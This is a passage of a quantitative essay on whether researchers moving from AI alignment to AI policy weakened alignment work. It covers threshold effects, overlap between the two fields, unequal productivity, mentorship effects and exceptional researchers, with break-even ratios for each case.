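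If work on a problem brings benefits only once the problem is solved, the formula may not apply. Côté and Steuwer (2023) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that estimates of what a little more money or work will do are accurate only when benefits rise continuously with scale. Losing one researcher might have no effect on whether anyone solves alignment in time, or might decide it. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* defends ranking causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness by arguing that the returns curve can take any shape, including one where returns diminish only beyond a threshold. That is true, but someone still has to find out which shape the curve has for alignment.

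Some work also helps both fields, which makes the drain smaller. On the low guesses, the 20 policy workers would have replaced the 0.9 of a researcher lost if they spent 4.5 per cent of their effort on things as useful to alignment as a researcher's own work. On the high guesses they would need to spend 32 per cent, which is plausible for people who evaluate models but not for lobbyists. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists five active organisations in both its technical and non-technical tables: the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety. Together they have 105 technical and 70 non-technical FTEs, about a sixth of one field and a seventh of the other. Sharing an employer makes it more likely, though not certain, that two people help each other. Some alignment research also helps policy, so losing a researcher may have hurt policy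 too.

### If people are not interchangeable

The calculation counts each person suited to alignment as one average researcher. 80,000 Hours' research review *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that in many ordinary jobs the top 1 per cent of workers produce 3 to 4 per cent of the output. In science, publishing and start-ups the best account for much more, and about 1 per cent of founders in one sample held 80 per cent of the equity. If each lost researcher would have produced as much as five average ones, the 2022 break-even ratios fall from 67 and 9 to 13 and 1.9.

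That adjustment is fair only if people could have known in advance who would do well. Lottery winnings are very unequal too, but no ticket is better than another beforehand. The clearest evidence 80,000 Hours found that differences between people are partly predictable comes from science, where scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications. It also pointed out that citations exaggerate differences in ability, because scientists tend to cite papers that others already cite. It concluded that future output is probably still very unequal in some important fields, but less so than past records suggest.

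Policy workers may differ in ability as much as researchers do, and the same person could be outstanding in one field and mediocre in the other. *Against neglectedness* therefore recommends comparing person-cause pairs, and expects differences between them to outweigh diminishing returns in many cases. A reply on behalf of 80,000 Hours pointed out that the organization's framework already lets personal fit change the value of a cause up to a hundredfold. A difference that large would outweigh every other number in the calculation. Unequal talent makes the drain worse only if the people who moved were better suited to alignment than to policy.

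The loss is larger if it includes people who would have trained others. On the high guesses, if one of the 6.5 lost researchers would have become a manager and made room for five more people, the loss rises to 11.5 researchers, or 3.8 per cent of the field, and the break-even ratio falls from 9 to about 5. The loss also lasts longer if the field grows in proportion to the people already there to teach. In that case the field stays 2.2 per cent smaller. If new researchers would have arrived anyway, the 6.5 missing people are only 1.1 per cent of a field that reaches 600 in 2025. Policy's gain would rise in the same way if the 20 included future managers of policy teams.

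Suppose instead that only a few exceptional people can make progress on alignment, as some of the people Levin described believed. As a guess, say 30 people in the world were doing such work in 2022, and one in 100 of those suited to ordinary alignment research could have joined them. Even on the high guesses, the expected number of such people among the 20 who chose policy is only 0.065. The expected loss is 0.2 per cent of that work, and the break-even ratio is about 93, so the drain looks harmless.

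The answer is very different for exceptional people. Someone who could certainly have done this work would have added one thirtieth to it, or 3.3 per cent, but as an average recruit to policy they would have added only 1 per cent there. Alignment would have been the better choice for them even if it mattered only a third as much as policy. On these numbers, Levin was right to keep an exception for such people when he reversed his advice. An Olympiad medal may help to identify them, but it predicts how much mathematics a person will publish, which may differ from their ability to solve alignment.
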